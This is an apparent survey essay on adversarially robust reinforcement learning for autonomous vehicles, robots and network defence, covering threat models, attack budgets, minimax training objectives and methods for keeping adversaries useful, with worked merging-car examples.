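# Adversarially robust reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles, cyber defence and robots: how the safety claim is made and tested

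## What adversarially robust reinforcement learning is, and why it is said to make machines safer

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers use the method to drive cars, control robots and defend computer networks. Adversarially robust reinforcement learning adds an opponent, usually a second program, which looks for situations where the first fails. The first program then trains on those situations.

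Researchers often present the result as a gain in safety. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call the weakness of learned driving programs under attack a critical barrier to using them on real roads. They report that their method raised the success rate by at least 27.9% over earlier methods and describe this as an improvement in safety. Several further steps are needed to conclude from such a score that a car is safer.

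### A car joining a motorway

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, trained a program for a single manoeuvre, moving a car from a slip road into dense traffic within a merging zone 70 metres long. Twice a second, the program picks one of five actions: move left, move right, accelerate, slow down or carry on. A conventional controller turns that choice into steering and acceleration.

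The state is the full condition of the road at a given moment, including every vehicle's position and speed. The observation is what the program receives through the car's sensors. The two may differ because sensors are imprecise, as Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*. In the merging task, the program receives each nearby vehicle's distance ahead and to the side, its relative speed in both directions, and a marker for whether the car can detect it. The policy is the trained program, usually a neural network, that maps each observation to an action.

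The score after each action is the reward. Li and colleagues gave the car 0.1 whenever its speed was close to the traffic's average and took away 0.5 when it was not, with further fixed amounts for safety and for completing the merge. Training aims to maximise the discounted return, which adds up all the rewards to come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.95 and a crash gives a reward of −10. A car that keeps pace with the traffic for three seconds and then crashes receives six rewards of 0.1 followed by the penalty, so its return is about −6.8. A car that drops back for those three seconds, merges behind and keeps pace from then on has a return of about −1.2. Training favours the second behaviour because its return is higher, even though each of its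 first six rewards is lower.

This sum is the policy's only measure of good driving, so designers have to put everything they care about into the reward. A policy with a high return is safe only to the extent that the reward represents safety. *Z-Merge* (2025), another system for motorway merging, includes a penalty that grows as the car nears the end of the slip lane, to stop it from waiting there. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, inspected 110 red-light violations by a policy they had trained for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. In about 16% of them, the car had swerved into the oncoming lane to get round the stop line, because their simulator penalised only crossing the line itself.

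### Training in simulation

Trial and error involves many crashes, so nearly all of this training happens in simulators. Li and colleagues trained their policy for half a million steps, or roughly 69 hours of driving at two decisions a second. They then ran it 400 times at each of three traffic densities, and it crashed in 0.3% to 0.5% of the runs, or one or two crashes per density. Crash rates like these measure nominal performance, which is how well a policy does when nobody is attacking it.

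A vehicle's behaviour can also depend on safety checks outside its learned policy, so a claim about the policy alone does not cover the whole vehicle. Li and colleagues' system predicts where each chosen action would lead and replaces any that would end in a collision. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, describes a separate safety layer that screens the manoeuvres its learned policy proposes.

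A simulator is also only an approximation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a battery whose voltage sags under load, so that a robot's motors deliver less force than they did in simulation. Few simulators model this. The paper distinguishes such mismatches between simulation and reality from the resulting difference in a policy's performance, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the expected discounted return of policy π. This performance difference is the sim-to-real gap that matters for safety. It can be large even when the simulator looks good, because a policy may score well by exploiting the simulator's errors. If the policy tolerates the mismatches, the gap can be small even with a crude simulator.

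Domain randomisation is the most common way to build that tolerance. The simulator randomly varies its physics, noise and disturbances during training, in the hope that real conditions will fall within the range. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated car a random tyre grip and multiplied its steering and acceleration commands by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Before any real car was involved, they moved their policies from this simulator to CARLA, a more detailed one. Policies trained without the hidden factors made no meaningful progress there because they steered too much or too little.

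To supply the traffic that randomised physics lacks, many researchers use self-play, in which copies of the policy drive all the other vehicles too. The appeal, according to *TerraZero* (2026), is that the traffic improves along with the policy, so training gets harder without anyone designing harder lessons. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, with up to 150 road users in each world. They varied the reward from one road user to the next, so that some drove cautiously and others ran red lights. In simulation, the finished policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

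However, copies of one policy share habits that people do not. *SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters in which two cars would collide if neither gave way. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road yielded to the one on the side road. Hiding the give-way line from both cars changed the outcome in only one encounter. The policy had learned to decide which car goes first when it meets a copy of itself, apparently without using the give-way rule that a human driver would expect it to follow.

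### Adding an adversary

In self-play the other drivers have their own destinations and usually gain nothing from a crash. Adversarial training puts in an adversary that does gain. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots alongside a second policy that pushed them off balance. Whatever reward the robot earned, the adversary lost. The researchers held the adversary fixed while the robot's policy improved, then held the robot's policy fixed while the adversary improved, and repeated the cycle. In symbols, the aim is

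max over π of [ min over ν of J(π, ν) ]

where π is the policy, ν the adversary and J the expected discounted return. The inner part is the worst-case return, the lowest total reward the adversary can force on the policy. Domain randomisation maximises an average over random conditions instead. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, accordingly treat adversarial training as domain randomisation aimed at the bad tail of the range rather than its mean.

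The adversary needs limits, because an all-powerful one always wins and the policy learns nothing from it. In *ARC*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) let an adversary drive the car in front on a simulated motorway and rewarded it for shrinking the gap behind. They capped its braking at 6 metres per second squared and kept its speed between 12 and 30 metres per second, so that the following car could have avoided every crash. Such limits are part of the threat model, which specifies the adversary's goal, what it knows, and what it can change and by how much. Even within these limits, a learned adversary finds bad cases but is not guaranteed to find the worst one.

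### Three arguments for the safety claim

The most direct argument is that people attack these machines. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, reviews known attacks, including false GPS signals, commands injected into a vehicle's internal network, and stickers that make a camera system misread a road sign. Because planning and control rely directly on perception, a camera error can make the vehicle steer wrongly.

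Attackers on the street have used cruder methods. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports about 30 incidents since September 2026 of one man throwing eggs at driverless taxis. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that he pulls in front of the cars, then boxes them in with cones, which they treat as marking a no-go zone. Waymo, the operator, put the cost at about $2,000. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a more serious case in San Francisco, where vandalism left a passenger stuck and in danger. These cases show that attackers exist, but they are weaker evidence for adversarial training as a remedy, since a car that stops for a cone is doing what its designers intended, and training against false sensor readings would not free it.

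A second argument reaches beyond attackers. Pinto and colleagues put it forward as a hypothesis: a policy that withstands all disturbances will also withstand the ordinary differences between training and use. Their reasoning is that many such differences act like extra forces. A surface with more friction than expected behaves like a push against the direction of motion. Nobody can list every difference in advance, but an adversary can search for the pushes that hurt most. They trained 50 policies for each task, and on four of their five tasks the adversarially trained policies earned more on average than ordinary ones even when nothing was disturbing them. (On the fifth, an easy balancing task, the two did about equally well.)

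That result supports the hypothesis for simple simulated bodies. But the hypothesis is about all disturbances, and training covers only those that a particular adversary finds within its force limit. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which compared simulated training with the measured behaviour of a test vehicle, warns that a trained adversary may miss the disturbances that real vehicles encounter.

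The third argument is that, unlike a weakness in one human driver, a flaw in a policy may be shared by every car in a fleet, so whoever finds it in one car has found it in all of them. Denver is a modest example, since the same cones worked on car after car. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues provide the technical basis, describing attacks that carry over between differently built vision models. Attacks carry over almost automatically between identical copies. An average failure rate can therefore understate the risk from an attacker. If a policy fails in one situation in a million, ordinary traffic will seldom produce that situation, but an attacker who knows of it can produce it at will. Using the same policy in every car also helps the defender afterwards, because one repair can go out to the whole fleet.

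### The claim in five links

These arguments are reasons to use adversarial training, but it has made a given machine safer only if five further propositions are all true.

1. The policy withstands the adversary it trained against. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, tested this with simulated humanoid robots playing contact games. His adversaries beat most of the self-play policies they faced, often by flailing on the ground. After further training, with half of the games against such an adversary, a beaten policy could withstand it.

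2. It withstands new adversaries. When Gleave repeated the attack on the retrained policy, he found another adversary that beat it, this time by tripping it up. Kuutti and colleagues, who trained against several adversaries at once, had more success: their policy had up to 90.25% fewer collisions with newly trained adversaries than the original had.

3. The improvement carries over to the real system. Pinto, Gleave and Kuutti and their colleagues all worked in simulation, so their results leave this link untested.

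4. The attacks studied resemble what causes harm in use. Much early research let the adversary alter a policy's sensor readings directly. Gleave objects that other drivers can influence what a car's camera sees but cannot change arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear.

5. The gain exceeds any loss in ordinary operation. When Kuutti and colleagues trained against the adversary alone, the car became over-cautious or forgot how to drive in normal traffic. An extra penalty for straying from its original behaviour removed the loss. He and Xu judge that the caution pays when conditions are unknown and failure is expensive, and otherwise wastes performance.

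The fifth link is hard to establish because attacks are rare compared with ordinary journeys. Suppose that someone interferes with one car journey in 10,000, and that adversarial training cuts the chance of a crash on those journeys from 50% to 5%. This prevents 4.5 crashes per 100,000 journeys overall. If the retrained policy also causes five extra crashes per 100,000 ordinary journeys, the roads become slightly more dangerous. A test of 400 simulated runs is far too small to detect a change of that size.

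### How the three sectors differ

The attackers, the time available to respond and the consequences of failure differ by sector. Most people who have interfered with driverless cars on the street have been passers-by, who have to be there in person and can reach only a few cars at a time. The car has seconds or less to respond, and the consequences of failure range from a cleaning bill to a death.

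Robots face both accidental pushes and deliberate interference. Eklund, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, lists remote takeover, false sensor data and blocked communications among the threats, and says unpredictable behaviour could damage equipment and endanger people. A walking robot can lose its balance in a fraction of a second, too fast for a human supervisor to step in.

In cyber defence, the policy exists to counter attacks. Demontis and colleagues mention its use against network intrusions, malware and falsified data in industrial systems. The attacker is typically a skilled person working remotely, who can probe for weeks, watch how the defence responds and change tactics, though individual steps of the attack run at machine speed. A failure can mean stolen data or a halted service. A defender that overreacts can also halt a service itself by disconnecting a healthy server.

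## Stating which adversary the system must withstand

A claim that a policy withstands attack has no definite meaning unless it specifies which attacks. For example, a merging car that copes with a driver who brakes hard may still crash when its GPS position is wrong. Attack claims are also meaningful only under an explicit threat model, according to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026).

### What goes into a threat model

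A threat model begins with what the adversary can change. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy itself. An attacker who broadcasts a false GPS signal changes a car's observations. Someone who tampers with the steering changes its actions, so the wheels turn to a different angle from the one the policy selected. Ice or a heavy load changes the physical dynamics, meaning how the car responds to a given action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes an adversary that moves nearby vehicles after the car has chosen a manoeuvre but before it performs it.

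When several policies work as a team, an attacker may also interfere with the information they receive or exchange. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likens an adversary that reads the agents' observations before altering them to a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone intercepts traffic between two computers and passes on a changed version. It uses a separate threat model for an adversary that must alter the observations without seeing them.

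An attacker can also interfere before the policy is in use. *TooBadRL* (2025) studies an attacker who tampers with training to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the policy take the attacker's chosen action whenever a trigger appears. Demontis and colleagues give the example of a car that drives normally until it meets a stop sign with a yellow sticker. Tests with false sensor readings can easily miss a backdoor, because the policy behaves normally without the trigger.

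The attack budget is the numerical limit on what the adversary may change. For sensor readings it is usually a single number, ε. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, use a common form in which no reading may differ from its true value by more than ε. Some budgets have several parts. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let an adversary alter the readings of m team members by at most ε each. They proved that the resulting increase in safety violations cannot exceed a ceiling that grows in proportion to ε but roughly with the square of m. Actual damage may grow more slowly, but the result suggests that the number of members an attacker can reach may matter more than the size of each error.

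Budgets also need a justification. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) based theirs for a four-legged robot on field experience, arguing that a push of 10,000 newtons on a 50-kilogram machine would reveal nothing useful. They also limited how quickly each disturbance could change, since real sensor errors seldom jump between extremes.

Researchers call an adversary white-box if it knows everything about the system, grey-box if it knows part of it, and black-box if it knows nothing. Demontis and colleagues consider the white-box case often unrealistic but useful for worst-case evaluation. The labels are imprecise, however. The adversary in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* knows the number of agents and the size and range of their observations, which would make it grey-box by Demontis and colleagues' definition.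 A list of what the adversary knows is clearer than a label. It should include whether the adversary is adaptive, meaning that someone can build or retrain it against the finished policy.

The adversary's goal determines what counts as a failure. Demontis and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attack. Attacks on integrity make the system do the wrong thing at a chosen moment, such as steering a car into a barrier. Attacks on availability stop the system working, as the man in Denver did when he boxed in taxis with cones. Attacks on privacy extract information about the policy or its training data.

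### The objective, and a merging car

With the threat model written into it, the aim of adversarial training becomes

max over π of [ min over ν in N of J(π, ν) ]

where N is the set of adversaries that the threat model allows, and J(π, ν) is again the expected return of policy π against adversary ν. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, write out the version for actions: the adversary adds an error to each action, and no component of the error may exceed ε. In every version the designer chooses the policy first and the adversary responds to it.

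The best policy depends on N, even when there are only two options. Suppose a car is merging and another car may cut in front of it with probability p. If the merging car keeps its speed, a cut-in leads to a crash with a reward of −1,000, so the expected reward is −1,000p. Slowing down avoids the crash but loses time, which gives a reward of −2. The adversary tries to make the expected reward as low as possible.

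| Who is on the road | Cost of keeping speed | Cost of slowing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, p = 0.001 | 1 | 2 | Keep speed |
| An adversary who can raise p to 0.01 | 10 | 2 | Slow |
| An adversary who can also tailgate, with a 0.02 chance of a rear collision costing 1,000 if the car slows | 10 | 22 | Keep speed |

Training against cut-ins alone would produce a car that slows. Against the adversary who also tailgates, that car has an expected loss of 22, more than twice that of a car with no adversarial training. Training a car to withstand one adversary can therefore make it more vulnerable to another. If q is the chance of a rear collision, slowing is better only when p is greater than q + 0.002.

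Something similar happens in trained neural networks. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) compared policies for Atari video games with and without adversarial training, and found that the adversarially trained ones were more sensitive to low-frequency changes (broad, gradual shifts across an image). Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, looked for harmful input changes by more natural means than a worst-case search, and found that ordinary training gave more robust policies than the leading adversarial methods. Neither result shows that adversarial training fails against the adversary it was designed for.

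### When the adversary changes what happens next

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. A transition probability, such as p in the merging example, is the chance of reaching a particular next state after a given action in a given state.

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of probabilities with a collection of possible ones, the uncertainty set, and lets the adversary choose among them. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits the idea to 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The objective keeps the same shape:

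max over π of [ min over P in U of J(π, P) ]

Here U is the uncertainty set and P is one complete choice of transition probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes one way to build U from data. Engineers estimate each probability from records, then include in U every value within a margin of that estimate. The margin is wider where there are fewer records. If the estimate of p is 0.001 but the records include few hostile drivers, U might include values of p up to 0.01.

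In the basic version, the adversary chooses once, at the start, and a policy with memory can exploit that. In Grand-Clément's example, the policy repeatedly chooses between two actions, and the adversary has decided which one always leads to a reward of 1 and which to nothing. A policy without memory can do no better than toss a coin every time, which collects half of the available reward. A policy with memory tosses a coin once, sees the result, and takes the rewarding action from then on. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the worst-case return is 4.9 without memory and 9.3 with it.

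An adversary that could swap the two actions in every round would remove this advantage. A threat model should therefore state whether the hostile conditions can change during a task. Worn tyres stay worn for the whole journey, so a policy can learn to allow for them, but a hostile driver can change tactics as soon as the car adjusts.

Even finding the worst case for one fixed policy may be impractical. Grand-Clément shows that for some uncertainty sets the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm for it stays fast as the problem grows. Researchers usually avoid this by assuming rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice in one state does not limit its choices in another. A stronger version also treats each action within a state separately. Rectangularity makes many training algorithms workable, but it can give the adversary more power than a real attacker has.

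The last row of the table assumed that an adversary could cut in on the merging car and tailgate it at once, but a single hostile driver has only one car and must choose. If the driver cuts in, the merging car's cost is 10 for keeping its speed and 2 for slowing. If the driver tailgates, the cost is 1 for keeping its speed and 22 for slowing. Suppose the merging car chooses at random, keeping its speed 69% of the time, and the driver cannot predict each choice. Its expected cost is then about 7.5 under either attack, compared with a worst-case cost of 10 if it always keeps its speed. An analysis that treated the two attacks as independent would leave out this option.

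### When the adversary changes only what the policy sees

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which models attacks that falsify sensor readings without changing the environment. The adversary shows the policy a different state, ν(s), from an allowed set of states similar to the true state, s. The policy chooses its action for ν(s), but the result depends on s. The paper's example is a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

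Robustness of this kind can require behaviour that performs poorly in normal conditions. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the adversary mixes up the readings so that the normally best policy always takes the wrong action and earns nothing. A policy that acts at random still earns something, because its actions do not depend on what it sees. Zhang and colleagues also proved that sometimes no memoryless policy is best in every state, so a designer may have to accept a worse result from one starting point to get a better one from another.

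Researchers use the name "robust reinforcement learning" for withstanding both changes in the environment and false observations, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing the two. A policy that has been shown to cope with slippery roads may still fail when it receives false distances.

### Why the lowest reward is not the greatest harm

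Both objectives measure the adversary's success by the reward the policy loses, which can be a poor measure of danger. Under the merging rewards described earlier, the car that crashed after three seconds had a return of about −6.8. A car that stays out of step with the traffic for 12 seconds without hitting anything has a return of about −7.1. An adversary trained to minimise return would therefore learn to cause the delay rather than the crash.

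Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, measured this effect by recording a safety cost separately from the reward. Their simulated car earned reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurred a cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. Without an attack, it averaged a reward of 561 and a cost of 0.16. They then introduced an adversary that altered the car's observations to raise its reward. The cost rose to 184 and the reward to 625, because the car could earn more by breaking the rules, so anyone monitoring only the reward would have seen an improvement.

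An older attack that was good at lowering reward did little to raise the cost, and in one task it did less damage than random noise. Liu and colleagues suggest that losing reward may have kept the car away from danger. (Shi and colleagues likewise found that an adversary paid to lower a walking robot's reward failed to make it fall.)

The remedy is to state the harm separately. Liu and colleagues' objective is to maximise reward subject to

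C(π, ν) ≤ κ for every ν in N

where C is the expected total safety cost and κ is the most that the designer will accept. Totals can still mislead, as *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) explains, because an attack that ends a run early leaves less time for violations to add up. Suppose that one attack makes a robot break a safety rule in 10% of 1,000 steps, for a total of 100. Another makes it break the rule in half of its steps, but the robot falls after 40 and the total is only 20. Researchers therefore need to report the rate of violations and the number of runs that ended early as well as the total.

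### Attacks and accidents

The mathematics is the same whether the adversary represents a deliberate attacker or chance. Nie and colleagues note that a machine's action may differ from the one its policy selected because of control errors, mismatches with the simulator, outside disturbances or a deliberate attack. A policy that withstands every error within the budget does so whatever the cause. One set of tests can therefore cover both attacks and accidents if they affect the policy in the same way, the budget is large enough for both, and the tests search for the worst case.

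Random tests are not enough to show that a system can withstand an adversary who chooses each action deliberately. Shi and colleagues pushed a simulated robot with a simple walking controller, using up to 100 newtons in each direction. They tried four standard kinds of random push, including full force in random directions, and the robot did not fall once in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary with the same force limit made it fall every time. The adversary's success does not, however, show how often ordinary knocks would make the robot fall.

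Even when the same tests cover natural disturbances and attacks, engineers have to estimate their frequencies separately. The policy does not affect how often strong gusts occur, which engineers can measure, but it does affect how often attacks occur, because people repeat whatever works.

The budget may also fit ordinary sensor faults but not intruders. Shi and colleagues allowed errors of up to 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its orientation, after measuring natural errors of almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor. An intruder who controlled that estimate could introduce an error of 30 degrees. Resistance to 3-degree errors is good evidence about ordinary sensor faults, but it covers intruders only if another safeguard catches larger errors.

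### A threat model for each sector

The robot entries below come from Shi and colleagues, who used them against a controller from a winning team in an underground robotics competition. The hostile driver's speed and braking limits come from Kuutti and colleagues. The other car and network entries are illustrative.

| | Car merging onto a motorway | Four-legged robot | Network defender |
|---|---|---|---|
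| What the adversary can change | The movements of one nearby car | Speed and turning commands, the robot's estimate of its orientation, and forces on its feet | Activity on computers that the attacker has broken into, and the alerts they send |
| Attack budget | Speeds of 12 to 30 m/s and braking of up to 6 m/s², always leaving the merging car a way to avoid a crash | Commands within 0.5 m/s and 0.5 rad/s, errors of 3 degrees and forces of 15 newtons, each changing by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds | One office computer out of 200 at the start, false alerts from at most 10 computers at once, and 30 days |
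| Knowledge | Has watched the fleet drive but cannot inspect the policy | Receives everything that the controller receives and can practise against it in simulation | Knows which product is in use and can watch its reactions but cannot inspect the policy |
| Goal | A collision with the merging car | A fall or a blow to the robot's body | To copy the customer database, or to make the defender disconnect a server that staff need |
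| Not covered | False sensor readings, remote access, tampering with training | Joint-sensor errors, an intruder with control of the software, tampering with training | Staff with administrator rights, tampering with training |

The last row lists the dangers that need other safeguards and other evidence. For the car, these include false GPS signals and misleading stickers, which feature in much of the research on attacks. Success against the hostile driver would not show that the car can withstand them.

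The network budget is measured in computers and days because a computer either sends an alert or doesn't, so a small numerical error has no obvious meaning. The network attacker also has two possible goals, theft and halting the service, for the same reason that the merging car needed protection from both tailgaters and cut-ins. A defender trained only to prevent theft could learn to disconnect computers at the slightest suspicion, and an attacker who wanted to halt the service could then do so just by raising a false alarm.

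## Choosing a training method

The choice of training method depends on the threat model and on how much simulated experience each method needs. A method that trains a second program can need twice as much as one that adds a term to the policy's training objective. Most methods train a policy and an adversary in turns, penalise actions that change when the inputs do, prepare the policy for altered actions, or build up a population of opponents.

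### Training the policy and the adversary in turns

Pinto and colleagues' robust adversarial reinforcement learning (2017) set the pattern of training the policy and the adversary in turns, each while the other stays fixed, until the results settle or the computing budget runs out. In 2021, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* applied the same loop to attacks on sensor readings, under the name ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). A fixed policy is part of the adversary's environment, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the adversary. The adversary is trained to lower the policy's reward over the whole run, so it can learn attacks that do no harm at first but reduce the reward later.

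*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why this foresight matters with two bridges over a valley, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is safer in fog. A policy will learn to take the wide bridge only if its training accounts for how bad readings would affect it halfway across.

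The method roughly doubles the number of simulated steps, as Nakanishi and colleagues point out, because each learner needs its own runs against the other. The merging car's 69 hours of simulated driving would become about 138. Nakanishi and colleagues' own method avoids the extra runs by using the policy's critic, a second network that estimates the future return from each state and action. They proved that the adversary's estimates are the policy's with the sign reversed, so both can use the same critic, and the algorithm calculates harmful readings directly from it.

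A learned observation adversary also has to output a false value for every sensor reading, which becomes impractical for a camera image. In a later version, PA-ATLA, the adversary instead chooses a target action for the policy, and a separate calculation searches for a false reading that produces that action.

### Why taking turns can fail

Alternating training may never settle. Suppose the merging car from the earlier example can also drop back early and wait for a later gap, and the hostile driver can also pull alongside and block the lane. The hostile driver can still use only one tactic at a time.

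| Cost to the merging car | Driver tailgates | Driver cuts in | Driver blocks the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Slow | 22 | 2 | 3 |
| Drop back early | 9 | 5 | 4 |

If the car keeps its speed, the driver does the most damage by cutting in. The car's best response to that is to slow down, the driver's best response to slowing is to tailgate, and the car's best response to tailgating is to keep its speed, which restarts the cycle. If training stops at an arbitrary point in this cycle, the car's worst-case penalty is 10 or 22. Dropping back has a worst-case penalty of only 9, but this training never reaches it because it is not the best response to any single tactic.

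Neural networks change gradually rather than jumping from one option to another, but similar difficulties occur. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that alternating training can fail to converge even on linear-quadratic problems, which are among the simplest in control engineering.

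The adversary also sometimes learns faster than the policy and applies disturbances so large that the policy cannot improve, as Lee and Lee (2026) note in *Taming the Adversary*. Wu and colleagues recorded the states that a simulated walking robot passed through during adversarial training. In many of them, the robot was close to the ground with almost no forward speed. A robot that has already fallen learns little, because none of its available actions makes much difference.

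Many algorithms train two critics and use the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value. The critics have been found to disagree more under attack, so the policy learns from estimates that are too low.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a narrow bridge to explain another cause of over-caution. A policy can recover from large errors in open country, but on the bridge the same errors make crossing impossible however long the policy trains. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, the policy learns to stay away from the goal. In the paper's small grid world, a standard worst-case method avoided the path to the goal altogether. An attack of fixed strength can therefore be too weak in most places and too strong in the few that matter. Rectangular uncertainty sets, which let the adversary choose the worst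 case in every state independently, make this more likely.

Adversarial training can also fail on tasks that need cooperation, because the adversary can sabotage them. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a small game in which one of the adversary's actions gives the policy −1 whatever the policy does. The adversary always picks that action, so the policy has nothing to learn from. The paper therefore allows only adversaries whose behaviour would be the best response to some possible partner. In the example game, this rules out the sabotage, and the policy learns to mix two actions equally, which guarantees it an average of 0.5 against the adversaries still allowed. The restriction suits misunderstandings between road users, but would be wrong for a threat model that includes someone willing to damage their own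 car.

### Keeping the adversary useful

The simplest remedy is a curriculum, in which the attack budget starts small and grows. Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo (2025), in *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, instead limited how well the adversary chooses. Their objective is

max over π of min over ν of [ J(π, ν) + βH(π) − αH(ν) ]

where H measures how random a player's actions are. When α is large, the adversary does best by acting almost at random. As α falls towards zero, it becomes a full worst-case opponent. The algorithm lowers α only while the policy's return stays above a set threshold.

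They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a target while a moving box got in its way. In rooms with two extra obstacles that it had not encountered in training, the robot scored 0.39 for robustness after training with the curriculum and 0.13 after ordinary alternating training. Robots trained with stationary or randomly moving obstacles scored zero. This is encouraging for the curriculum, but the test was small and entirely in simulation.

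Schott and colleagues vary the strength of the attack from state to state. They permit an attack only if a policy adapted to it could still achieve

Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α(Q_normal − Q_worst)

where Q is the best achievable return from that state and action, and α (here unrelated to the α above) lies between 0 and 1. If the normal return is 100, the worst case is 20 and α is 0.6, the attack has to leave at least 68 within reach. On a narrow bridge, only a weak attack meets that condition.

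In a simulated running task, policies trained at one attack strength were robust mainly at that strength. Training at random strengths gave broader protection. With α at 0.6, the policy got more reward than either of these kinds of policy, both at every attack strength tested and with no attack. The comparison used three training runs per setting and covered only attacks that used false observations.

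Wu and colleagues build the restraint into the adversary's reward:

r_adversary = −(r_policy + R(s))

R(s) is a risk score that rises when, for example, the robot's torso drops below a set height. The adversary therefore loses reward for keeping the robot close to falling. In five training runs on a walking task, easing the attack in risky states led to higher and steadier returns than ignoring risk, while attacking harder in those states badly disrupted training.

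Lee and Lee's cost-to-disturbance ratio needs no risk score and no schedule. The adversary maximises, and the policy minimises,

J₁ / J₂ = (total discounted cost) / (total discounted squared size of the pushes)

Doubling every push quadruples J₂, so the adversary gains only if the cost more than quadruples. With the ratio as defined, an adversary could also score well by hardly pushing at all, because even an undisturbed robot has some cost. In their updates, Lee and Lee add 1 to each normalising term to avoid dividing by values near zero, which also limits this effect.

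The results depended on the task. In the harder one, a cart balanced a pole with a joint in the middle, and a fall ended the run. Under a steady sideways force of 4 units, the ratio-trained policies fell in 8% of runs, while five other methods fell in 54% to 100%. With a single pole and no penalty for falling, ordinary alternating training did better, with a cost of 0.59 against 1.91 without disturbance and 28 against 34 under the strongest force. Lee and Lee suggest that restraining the adversary helps most when an unrestrained one could cause a fall from which the policy learns nothing. They trained each method 20 times, which makes the comparison fairly reliable, but the test forces were constant, so the results do not show how the policies would cope with an adaptive adversary.

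These remedies make the training adversary weaker than the threat model allows, at least some of the time. A real attacker has no reason to weaken the attack when the agent is on a narrow bridge or a robot is about to fall, so tests of the finished policy still need to use the full attack budget.

### Penalising actions that change with small input errors

When the threat is false sensor readings, training can do without a second learner. Regularisation methods add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

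L = L_RL + λ L_robust

The weight λ sets how much normal reward the designer will give up for stability. Many of these methods use convex relaxation, which computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on a network's outputs for every reading within the attack budget.

SA-regularisation (the letters stand for state-adversarial) penalises the largest change that a permitted false reading could make to the policy's choice of action:

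L_SA = max over s̃ within ε of s of D( π(·|s), π(·|s̃) )

D measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities. Suppose the merging car slows with probability 0.7 when the measured gap is 20 metres, but 0.2 when it is 21. If the budget allows an error of 1 metre, the penalty is at least 0.5, and training pushes the two probabilities closer together.

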